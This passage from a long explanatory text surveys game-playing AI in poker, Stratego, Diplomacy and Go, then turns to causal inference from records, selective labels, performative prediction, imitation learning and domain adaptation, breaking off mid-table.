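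This procedure approaches the equilibrium as each player's regret per pass falls. Regret is how much more a player could have earned by using one fixed strategy throughout. If neither player's regret exceeds ε per pass, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their average strategy while the other plays theirs, because the game is zero-sum. Total regret grows as the square root of the number of passes, so making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many passes.

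### Searching over beliefs

The game tree of two-player no-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁴ points, far too many to visit. Chess programs avoid a similar problem by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. To do the same in poker, *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) expands the idea of a position into a *public belief state*, which consists of the probabilities of all the hidden cards, given the players' policies and the actions everyone has seen. For example, the first player may have bet and have a three in four chance of holding a king. A state described this way has a definite value, so a network can learn to estimate it and the search can stop there.

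Libratus, built at Carnegie Mellon University, combined CFR with search during play. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game, as Fortune (2019) reported, winning 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual win rate at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus used over 15 million core-hours, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026).

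Its successor Pluribus (2019) played six-player hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University describes two tests. In one, 13 professionals, five at a time, played 10,000 hands against Pluribus. In the other, two champions each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives the program's winning margins as 4.8 and 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

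These methods can list every hand a player might hold. A list of Stratego arrangements would need more than 10³³ entries.

### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

DeepNash, from the AI company DeepMind, played Stratego without using search. It learned by *self-play*, in which a program trains on games against itself. When information is hidden, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies without settling. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the first mostly shows heads, the second learns to show tails, so the first switches to tails, and so on. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) stopped this cycling by penalising each player for moving away from a reference strategy. Play then settles at a stable point, which becomes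 the next reference. In theory, repeating this leads to an equilibrium.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest Stratego website, and reached third place in the site's rankings, behind the best human players.

Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos overtook them in 2025. It also penalises movement away from a reference, but starts with strong penalties and large updates and reduces both as it learns. A second network then learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from games the finished program plays against itself. Before each move, Ataraxos uses that network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces. It plays candidate moves forward under these arrangements and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that turn out better, all in little more than a second.

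Ataraxos played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, attendees played 40 more games against it and won two.

The main training run used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week and covered 163 million games. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main run used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash and that its computing cost a five-hundredth as much. Programs trained with the same methods also beat leading players of a shorter form of Stratego and set new records for machine play in two card games, the cooperative Hanabi and the Chinese *dou dizhu*.

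### What the simulator supplies

The opponent's cards are hidden from the player but not from the software that deals them. All these programs trained in a simulator with exact rules, which could start another game at any time and report the result without error, so their feedback avoided several of the faults found in other tasks. A person who folds in poker never learns what a call would have earned, but CFR can calculate it because it has access to both hands. Ataraxos could check its guesses about hidden pieces against the actual pieces in every training game. An operator would have to open a gearbox after every prediction to do the same.

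DeepNash made less use of the hidden information. It learned from what each player could see and from the results, without explicitly modelling the opponent's pieces. Its success suggests that an exact score and a vast number of games can be enough, even if the learner never sees the hidden pieces.

A lender has no such simulator. She could write software that invents applicants and their repayments, but she would have to supply the repayment rate of the people she rejects, which is what she wants to find out. A company negotiating a contract faces hidden information much as a poker player does, but nobody can list every move the other side could make or replay the negotiation a million times. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

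### More players and mixed motives

The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games fails with a third player, even if gains and losses still cancel. Suppose three people each secretly choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. If all three toss fair coins, they break even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two of them agree in advance to follow the same random list, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses one chip per round on average, whatever she does.

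No theorem therefore guarantees that Pluribus plays well. The evidence that it does comes from its results against professionals, in a game whose rules forbid players to cooperate.

When players have some interests in common, a game may also have several equilibria, and players following different ones can do badly together. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another. Cars trained only with copies of themselves could learn either, and they would crash in a country that drives on the other side.

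In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private before moving their armies at the same time. A program that learned to negotiate only by playing copies of itself might develop a code that people can't understand. Meta therefore trained the language model in Cicero, the program it introduced in 2022, on messages from about 40,000 games between people, and combined the model with strategic planning. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

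Later Diplomacy systems needed less specialised training. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports surpassing Cicero with a language model fine-tuned on 1.5 per cent as much data. Its method chooses orders for the armies, so it doesn't show that a system could negotiate without learning human language. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary language models playing the full game, including negotiation, with no extra training. The larger models played best. These models had already learned human language and many human conventions from their original training text.

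### Language models at the card table

General-purpose language models contain a lot of knowledge about poker but play it much worse than specialised programs. Provost and colleagues had several models each play 5,000 hands of two-player hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play.

| | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning** | 16 |
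| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 20 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 31 |
| **Folding every hand** | 65 |
| **GPT-4** | 136 |

The improvement since GPT-4 took less than three years. But GPT-5.3 still misread about 2 per cent of its own hands, for instance by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. It also randomised too little. When it raised after an opening bet, it nearly always had one of the best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold.

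GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the models would lose by being predictable. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often, but would soon lose to one who noticed the pattern. Similarly, the models would probably lose more to a player who studied them.

Li and colleagues improved the results with rules written by experienced players. Their software summarises the cards and earlier bets, retrieves advice for that situation and narrows the model's choices. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. This suggests that much of the problem was applying knowledge the model already had, which *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* calls a "knowing–doing" gap. However, these players had learned from equilibrium programs, so their advice contains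 some results of those programs' long computations.

New games are a better test of generalisation, since a model's training data may include thousands of pages about hold'em. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that generates two-player card games with betting and hidden information. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its lead over the next three was within the margin of error. On 27 games with known equilibria, the strongest models played about evenly against equilibrium strategies, while weaker models lost to them.

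Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier ones. The strongest models can therefore play some unfamiliar hidden-information games well from the rules alone, without millions of practice games. But these games are far smaller than hold'em (one has a deck of eight cards), and a model can break even against equilibrium play and still be predictable. The gap between the best and worst models also widened from 3.3 chips per game overall to 5.6 on the eight hardest games.

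### Beaten by strange moves at Go

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs have been far stronger than any person for years. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, in more than 97 per cent of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

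More computation helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the winning strategy from game records and won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried nine rounds of attack and defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender, beat the defender's final version in 81 per cent of games. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network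 with a transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An idealised form of self-play converges to an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but an actual network trains only on situations from its own games. Two copies of a good player gain little by building these rings, so a mistake about them can go uncorrected for millions of games.

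Wang and colleagues suggest that methods such as CFR and DeepNash's may be more robust, but the match against Niemeijer doesn't show whether Ataraxos is, because he had only 20 games to find a weakness. The attacker that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor, and it could consult KataGo's network throughout.

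## What can recorded data not reveal when a hidden factor drives both action and outcome?

Hospital records don't show what would have happened if a patient had received a treatment that the doctor withheld. A model trained on those records has to infer the effect from other patients, whom the doctor may have had good reasons to treat differently. A poker program can avoid this problem by replaying a hand to calculate what a call would have earned.

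Suppose 1,000 patients have a severe form of a disease and 1,000 have a mild form. A treatment cuts deaths from 40 to 30 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 900 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among them | Untreated | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| **Mild** | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
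| **Everyone** | 1,000 | 275 (27.5%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but it looks harmful in the bottom row because nine in ten treated patients were severe cases. Severity is the *confounder* here. If doctors treated everyone, 17.5 per cent would die, compared with 25 per cent if they treated nobody.

If the records leave out severity, only the bottom row remains. Records of two million patients would make the figures of 27.5 and 13 per cent more precise, but they would still not show whether the treatment works. At least three different worlds would produce the same records:

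| | Deaths if doctors treat nobody | Deaths if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **The treatment helps, and doctors give it mostly to severe cases** | 25% | 17.5% |
| **The treatment does nothing, and doctors give it to patients who are likelier to die anyway** | 20.25% | 20.25% |
| **The treatment harms, and doctors choose patients by coin toss** | 13% | 27.5% |

A model that predicts deaths from these records would be equally accurate in all three worlds, as long as doctors kept choosing patients in the same way. It would fail only when someone used it to decide whom to treat.

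### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort questions about cause and effect into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first, *observation*, covers how often patients die when a doctor has chosen to treat them. In the example, P(death | treated) is 27.5 per cent. The second, *intervention*, covers how many would die if somebody imposed the treatment on everyone. Pearl writes this as P(death | do(treat)), which is 17.5 per cent in the example. The third, *counterfactual*, covers what would have happened to patients had they been treated differently, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it.

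Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual question. Suppose a trial shows that 40 in 100 severe patients die without a treatment and 30 in 100 die with it. The treatment may save 10 patients and kill none, so that all 30 who die with it would have died anyway. Or it may save all 40 who would otherwise have died and kill 30 others who would have lived. The trial gives the same result in both cases, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same person.

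Bareinboim and colleagues describe the world with a *structural causal model*, which has one equation for each recorded quantity and a probability distribution over the outside factors that feed into the equations. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that information from one level almost never determines all the answers at a higher level. Here "almost never" means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

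There are no exceptions between the first two levels, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states. Whenever the recorded quantities are related, one can build a rival model in which a single hidden cause drives all of them and none affects another, as in the second of the three worlds above. There are a few exceptions between the second and third levels, such as a lamp that always does exactly what its switch does.

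The limit holds however much computing power or data the learner has. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning at the first level and reinforcement learning at the second, because a reinforcement learner acts and sees what follows. Their theorem still allows causal conclusions from records, but such conclusions need assumptions that the records can't supply, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also stress in *Causal Inference*.

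### What restores the answer

The simplest remedy is to record the confounder. If severity is recorded, an analyst can calculate the death rate within each severity group and weight the groups by their share of all patients, which gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The misleading figure of 27.5% comes from weighting the groups by their share of treated patients, 0.9 and 0.1.

The calculation needs an accurate record of severity, though. Suppose the notes classify severity correctly for 80 per cent of patients, with errors at random. The same calculation then gives 25.8 per cent deaths if doctors treat everyone and 15.0 per cent if they treat nobody, so the treatment still looks harmful. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, the figures are 21.4 and 20.3 per cent, still in the wrong order. Each severity group must also contain both treated and untreated patients. If doctors treated every severe case,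 the records could not show how severe patients fare without treatment.

*3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, describes two ways to find the effect of an intervention: calculating it from a causal model, as above, or running a randomised trial. In a trial, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, so severity can't influence the choice and the two groups differ only by chance. With 1,000 patients in each group, the expected gap of 7.5 percentage points would be about four times its standard error, which is enough to settle a question that two million ordinary records could not.

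When a trial is impossible, an *instrument* may provide some of the information a trial would. An instrument affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. An example is a rota that assigns each patient by chance to one of two doctors, one of whom gives the treatment more readily than the other.

| | Severe patients treated | Mild patients treated | Share treated | Deaths |
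|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious doctor** | 400 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 40% | 210 (21%) |
| **Eager doctor** | 500 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 60% | 195 (19.5%) |

These figures add up to the totals in the original records. The eager doctor treats 20 more of every 100 patients, and 1.5 fewer die, so each extra treatment lowers the risk of death by 1.5/20, or 7.5 percentage points. The analyst needs to know which doctor each patient saw, but not how ill anyone was.

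The calculation assumes that the rota is random, that the doctors differ in no other way that affects survival, and that the eager doctor treats everyone the cautious one would. It also measures the effect only on patients whom the two doctors would treat differently. In this example, half of those patients are severe cases, so the answer matches the average for all patients. If they had all been mild cases, the answer would have been 5.

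### What the records still rule out

An analyst with no experiment, severity record or instrument can still set limits on the treatment's effect. Half the patients went untreated, and if doctors had treated them, anything from none to all of them might have died. The death rate would therefore be between 13.75 per cent (half of 27.5) and 63.75 per cent if everyone were treated, and between 6.5 and 56.5 per cent if nobody were. Treating everyone instead of nobody could prevent up to 42.75 deaths per hundred patients or cause up to 57.25.

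For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so it never shows whether the treatment helps. Assumptions can narrow it. If the analyst assumes that doctors mostly treated the sicker patients, who would have died at least as often as the others with or without treatment, then the treatment causes at most 14.5 deaths per hundred, the gap in the raw records. This limit depends on an assumption about doctors that the analyst can't check from the records.

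### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home.

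The team decided not to use neural networks on patients, even though they were the most accurate models in the project. The team could have corrected for asthma but worried that the networks had learned other, similar rules that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86 per cent of whom had died. They used a type of model whose parts a doctor can inspect and edit. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it learned the asthma rule again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the team suspected the same cause. Doctors could delete or reverse such a rule, but only if someone knew enough medicine to find it suspicious.

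Testing on held-out patients would have supported the rule instead of exposing the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model suits a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under existing care. The model's predictions are correct for that question, which is at the first level, but deciding whom to admit is a question at the second level.

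Recording each patient's care would have helped only if some patients with asthma had received less care. Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care to learn its effect is usually unethical.

### Outcomes seen only for people who were released

Judges in the United States decide whether a defendant may go free before trial, partly by predicting whether the person would commit a crime or miss a court date. A court learns what released defendants do, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

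In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check a model stricter than the loan officers, since they had approved the loans it would have refused, but he could not check a more lenient one, since there were no repayment records for applicants the officers had rejected. The officers might also have relied on impressions they never wrote down, so approved applicants with similar paperwork were not a reliable guide to whether the rejected ones would have repaid.

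Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges much as the example above uses the rota. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would jail, so the data include how such defendants behave once released. In one simulation, an algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

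Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues instead ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Judges there chose between releasing a defendant on a signature and requiring a cash deposit. In about half of roughly 1,900 cases, selected at random, the judge also saw a recommendation based on a risk score. A fixed formula calculates this score from the defendant's age and criminal history.

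We can't calculate how often the judges were wrong, because we don't know what the defendants who had to pay cash would have done if released on a signature. But we can calculate the difference in error rates with and without the score. Let p be the unknown share of defendants who would offend if released on a signature. A judge makes an error by releasing one of them or by demanding cash from someone who would not have offended. If f is the share of all defendants who are released and then offend, and c is the share who must pay cash, the rate of the second error is c − (p − f). The total error rate is therefore 2f + c − p. Since chance decided which judges saw the score, p is the same on average in both groups, and it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other.

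By this measure the score made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. They disagreed with its recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when they couldn't see it and in about 25 per cent when they could.

It is harder to determine whether the score would do better alone, because it never decided a case. In 9.4 per cent of the cases where judges didn't see the score, they demanded cash from a defendant whom it would have released. If all of those people would have offended, using the score would add 9.4 points of error, and if none would have, it would remove 9.4, so the comparison is uncertain by 18.8 points. In another 20.7 per cent of cases the score was stricter than the judge, and the outcome was known. Combining both arms of the trial narrows the range, and Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the score alone would make more errors than judges in predicting missed court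 dates and violent crime. It would demand cash from too many people who would have behaved. A large language model in the judge's place also did worse.

These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' larger claims for algorithms. The Wisconsin score is a simple formula, whereas their algorithm was trained on a large dataset to make this prediction. But their gains come from a simulation that assumes judges receive comparable cases, an assumption the trial's comparison doesn't need. D'Amour adds that the two kinds of error affect different people. A lender notices every default, but a wrongly refused loan harms only the applicant.

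### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. When they compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

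A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues in 2024, pointed to one of the many possible causes of a low score in a new hospital. Using scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. This fell to 62 per cent when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection.

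Much of the model's apparent skill therefore seems to have come from the tests and treatments that doctors ordered once they suspected sepsis. The records available to the model included these orders but not the suspicion that led to them. Such an alarm is accurate when the doctor already suspects sepsis and no longer needs it. Epic has since revised the model.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

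Even a sepsis alarm that worked perfectly would have some of its warnings recorded as false alarms, because doctors would treat the flagged patients in time and some would never develop sepsis. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to cases where a forecast influences what it predicts.

Suppose 20 per cent of a group of patients die with ordinary care, and for each percentage point of forecast risk the hospital gives enough extra care to lower the death rate by half a point. If the model forecasts 20 per cent, 10 per cent die. Retrained on those records, the model forecasts 10 per cent, so the hospital gives less extra care and 15 per cent die. Further rounds of retraining lead to death rates of 12.5 and 13.75 per cent, and the rate eventually settles at about 13.3 per cent, where it matches the forecast.

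If the hospital responded more strongly, cutting the death rate by 1.2 percentage points for each point of forecast risk, retraining would never settle. A forecast of 20 per cent would prevent every death, the next forecast would be zero, and the death rate would return to 20 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. When forecasts are scored by squared error, as here, the outcome must change by less than one point for each point of forecast.

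A forecast that has settled is accurate, but it may still be doing harm. Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers it considers risky, and their default rate is 4 per cent plus 0.6 percentage points for every point of forecast risk. The forecasts settle at 10 per cent, and 10 per cent of the borrowers default. The lender's records would look the same if 10 per cent defaulted whatever it charged. It could discover that a forecast of 5 per cent would have led to 7 per cent defaulting only by offering some of them a lower rate.

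### Models that imitate

Many AI systems learn by copying recorded behaviour. A self-driving car may learn from human drivers, and a language model learns first from text that people wrote. Such a system can pick up the wrong reason for an action even when the right one is in the data. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this *causal confusion* in 2019.

One of their examples is a car with a dashboard light that goes on when the driver brakes. A model trained to imitate the driver may learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose she brakes ten times in an hour, for five seconds each time, and the model has to predict her action every tenth of a second. Copying her previous action gives the wrong prediction only when she starts or stops braking, which happens 20 times in 36,000 predictions. This rule is 99.94 per cent accurate, but a car driven by it would never begin to brake.

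The researchers added the previous action to the screen in several video games. Imitators trained with this addition predicted the expert's moves well but often scored worse in the game than imitators with less information. The researchers then trained a policy that could work with many subsets of the inputs, and found the right subset by asking the expert a few questions or letting the policy play. Unlike the hospital records without severity, the driving records contain the needed information in those 20 moments, but ordinary training does little to make the model use it.

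A harder problem arises when the expert knows something that the imitator can't observe. Ortega and colleagues analysed it in 2021 for *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a series and include language models. For example, such a model trained on the hospital records without severity would learn that doctors treat half of all patients, so it would write "treat" for a new patient half the time. It would also learn that 90 per cent of treated patients turn out to be severe cases. After writing "treat" itself, it would therefore act as if this patient were 90 per cent likely to be a severe case. But it chose at random, so the true chance is still 50 per cent.

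Later evidence may not correct the mistake. If a blood test gives a result four times as common in mild cases as in severe ones, the chance of severe disease should fall to 20 per cent, but the model puts it at 69 per cent. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion* and suggest it may explain some of the false statements that language models make. Text by someone who knows a subject tends to be right, so a model that has guessed a date may treat its own guess as evidence that the writer knows the subject.

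The solution is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions. If it decides to treat a patient, it should not take that decision as evidence of how severe the illness is, and should update its belief only on what it observes afterwards. The belief update in the sealed gearbox example worked this way. A model cannot learn this behaviour from recordings of experts alone. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act while a teacher supplies the correct action, so that the data include the consequences of the model's own choices. Reinforcement learning also provides such data.

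### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues replied in 2023 that a model trained only on records can learn a strategy for finding causes, and later use it to answer questions that its training data didn't answer. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in small simulated systems where some variables affected others. In each episode the expert first changed variables to see what happened, then used the result to reach a goal. The researchers chose two variables and excluded from the training data every system in which the first influenced the second. When they tested the agent on systems where this link mattered most, it experimented, found the link and used it.

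This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records showed an expert intervening and the agent made its own interventions before it had to answer. A model that had read about many doctors who start a treatment, stop it and compare the results might learn to do the same with a new drug. It would still need permission to try the drug, and a disease where stopping and starting is safe. The strategy would be useless if the model had only the bottom row of the treatment table and could not act.

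Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model could apply such strategies after seeing a few examples, particularly when the examples came with explanations. In 2025 GX-Chen and colleagues tested language models more directly as experimenters, asking them to find out which objects switched on a machine by choosing what to place on it. The models did well when any one of those objects was enough, but much worse when the machine needed two together. Adults show a similar bias. The models did better when they were made to list possible rules and discard those that the evidence contradicted.

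In another 2025 test, Dettki and colleagues gave four models short descriptions of two causes with a common effect. If a lawn is wet and it has rained, for instance, a sprinkler becomes a less likely explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus made this inference, while the other two did not. Developers have since replaced all four models.

Both studies measure reasoning from sufficient evidence, which a better model can improve at. When the records omit severity, a model can at best recognise that the effect is undetermined and ask for the missing information. It may also have learned the answer from reports of randomised trials in its training text. Those reports help only if the treatment was tested on patients similar enough for the result to apply.

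## Why do models that master their training conditions fail in new ones?

What a model learns in training may not apply to different data, just as a medical trial may reveal little about patients who differ from its participants. Engineers often have plenty of labelled examples from one setting, the *source domain*, but want to use the model in another, the *target domain*, where they have few labels or none. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives an upper limit on the model's error in the target domain. Its running example is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used to sort a new user's.

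### A limit on the error in a new domain

For every rule h that the learner might choose, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the rule's errors in the target and source domains. The *divergence*, d, measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two candidate rules disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those shares across all pairs of candidates. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single candidate achieves.

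Suppose the trained filter gets 3 per cent of existing users' mail wrong, the best single candidate gets 1 per cent wrong in each domain, and ½d is ten percentage points. When two filters disagree about a message, one of them is wrong, so these two disagree on at most 3 + 1 = 4 per cent of existing users' mail, and therefore on at most 4 + 10 = 14 per cent of the new user's mail. The best candidate is wrong on 1 per cent of the new user's mail, so the trained filter is wrong on at most 15 per cent, which is the sum of the three terms, 3 + 10 + 2.

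An engineer can estimate the source error from held-out mail. She can estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages, because she can see whether two filters disagree without knowing which is right. In practice, she trains a classifier to guess which group of users a message came from. If the best classifier of a suitable kind misclassifies 45 per cent of each group, the divergence d is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2, which gives the ten points in the example.

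The full theorem adds an allowance for limited samples. This allowance depends on the *VC dimension* of the candidate rules, the largest number of messages that they can sort in every possible way. Even with a VC dimension of 10 and a million unlabelled messages from each group, the allowance is about seven percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is therefore more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

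### Why λ needs labels from the new domain

Part of λ is the error in the target domain, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. Suppose newsletters make up 30 per cent of everyone's mail, existing users want them, and a new user's messages look the same as theirs. The divergence is then zero. If she wants newsletters too, λ can also be zero. But if she considers them spam, any decision about a newsletter is wrong either for her or for the existing users, so λ is 30 percentage points. A filter that works perfectly for existing users would misclassify 30 per cent of her mail.

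Her unlabelled mail is the same in both cases, so her wishes can't be determined from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that if two target problems produce identical source data but require different predictions, no learner with access only to that data can guarantee a low error on both.

A few labels can settle the matter. If the new user sorts 20 messages, about six will be newsletters. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training on both domains, giving target errors weight α and source errors weight 1 − α. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). With the earlier figures, that limit is 12 points if the engineer ignores the new labels and six if she weights the two domains equally. Using only the 20 labels would remove the difference, but such a small sample is very noisy. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiment on sentiment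 classification, intermediate weights worked better than using either domain alone.

When there are no target labels, engineers can train a network to represent the two domains so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. This reduces the divergence, but *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that it also changes λ, which people usually assume to be small. Suppose 20 per cent of existing users' mail is spam, compared with 60 per cent of the new user's. If the network makes the two look identical, any filter that uses its output blocks the same share of both. If it blocks 20 per cent, it misclassifies at least 40 per cent of the new user's mail by letting spam through. If it blocks 60 per cent, it misclassifies at least 40 per cent of the existing users' mail by blocking ordinary messages. For any share in between, the two error rates still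 add up to at least 40 points, so λ is at least 40 points even though the divergence is zero.

In *testable learning*, a more cautious approach, the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a rule with a low error or rejects the target data. A mail filter of this kind could refuse to sort messages in an unfamiliar language, but it could not detect that a user dislikes newsletters, because her messages look the same as everyone else's.

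### Many models with the same test score

Even when some candidate works well in both domains, training may not find it. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues called a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained an image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones.

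The same paper illustrates the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, the growth rate of infections is the rate at which each infected person infects others minus the rate at which infected people recover. A growth rate of 0.1 per day could come from rates of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.5 and 0.4. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well. But in the standard model, the epidemic eventually infects about 80 per cent of the population with the lower rates and about 37 per cent with the higher ones. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two pairs, but collecting more early counts would not.

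For image classifiers, the equivalent of that measurement is a *stress test*, such as a set of pixelated photographs. An engineer who knows that users have poor cameras can use this test to choose among the copies, but she can't write a test for a problem nobody has thought of.

### Plain training and its competitors

By 2020 researchers had proposed many training methods to help models handle unfamiliar domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them on seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They trained each model on all but one of the domains in a collection and tested it on the remaining one. Ordinary training, implemented carefully, did about as well as the specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, since a developer who tunes them on the target domain is using labels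 she wouldn't have in practice.

Scores on these collections have since risen a great deal, largely because researchers now start from networks already trained on huge numbers of images and captions from the web. In 2025 Teterwak and colleagues examined how much of the improvement came from better methods. They separated the test images by how well the pre-trained network already matched each one to its correct label. Recent methods did very well on images with a good match, but every method they tested performed poorly on the others.

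This suggests that pre-training has helped mostly by making fewer images unfamiliar. That is enough for many users, because a network trained on millions of sketches can classify another sketch. But the improvement is weaker evidence that models have become better at handling something new.

### An agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer

A classifier gets one try at each input, but an agent can see that its first action failed and try another. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that ordinary reinforcement learning may not teach an agent to do this.

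In one task, an agent has to name the item of clothing in a picture. A wrong answer costs one point, and the agent must then guess again at the same picture. The right answer ends the episode. After enough training, the agent knows the answer for every training picture, so it never needs a second guess and doesn't learn how to make one. On a new picture, it either guesses right the first time or repeats the same mistake until the episode ends.

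Suppose the agent correctly estimates that a new picture is 60 per cent likely to show a shirt and 40 per cent likely to show a coat.

| Policy | When it finds the answer | Average number of wrong guesses |
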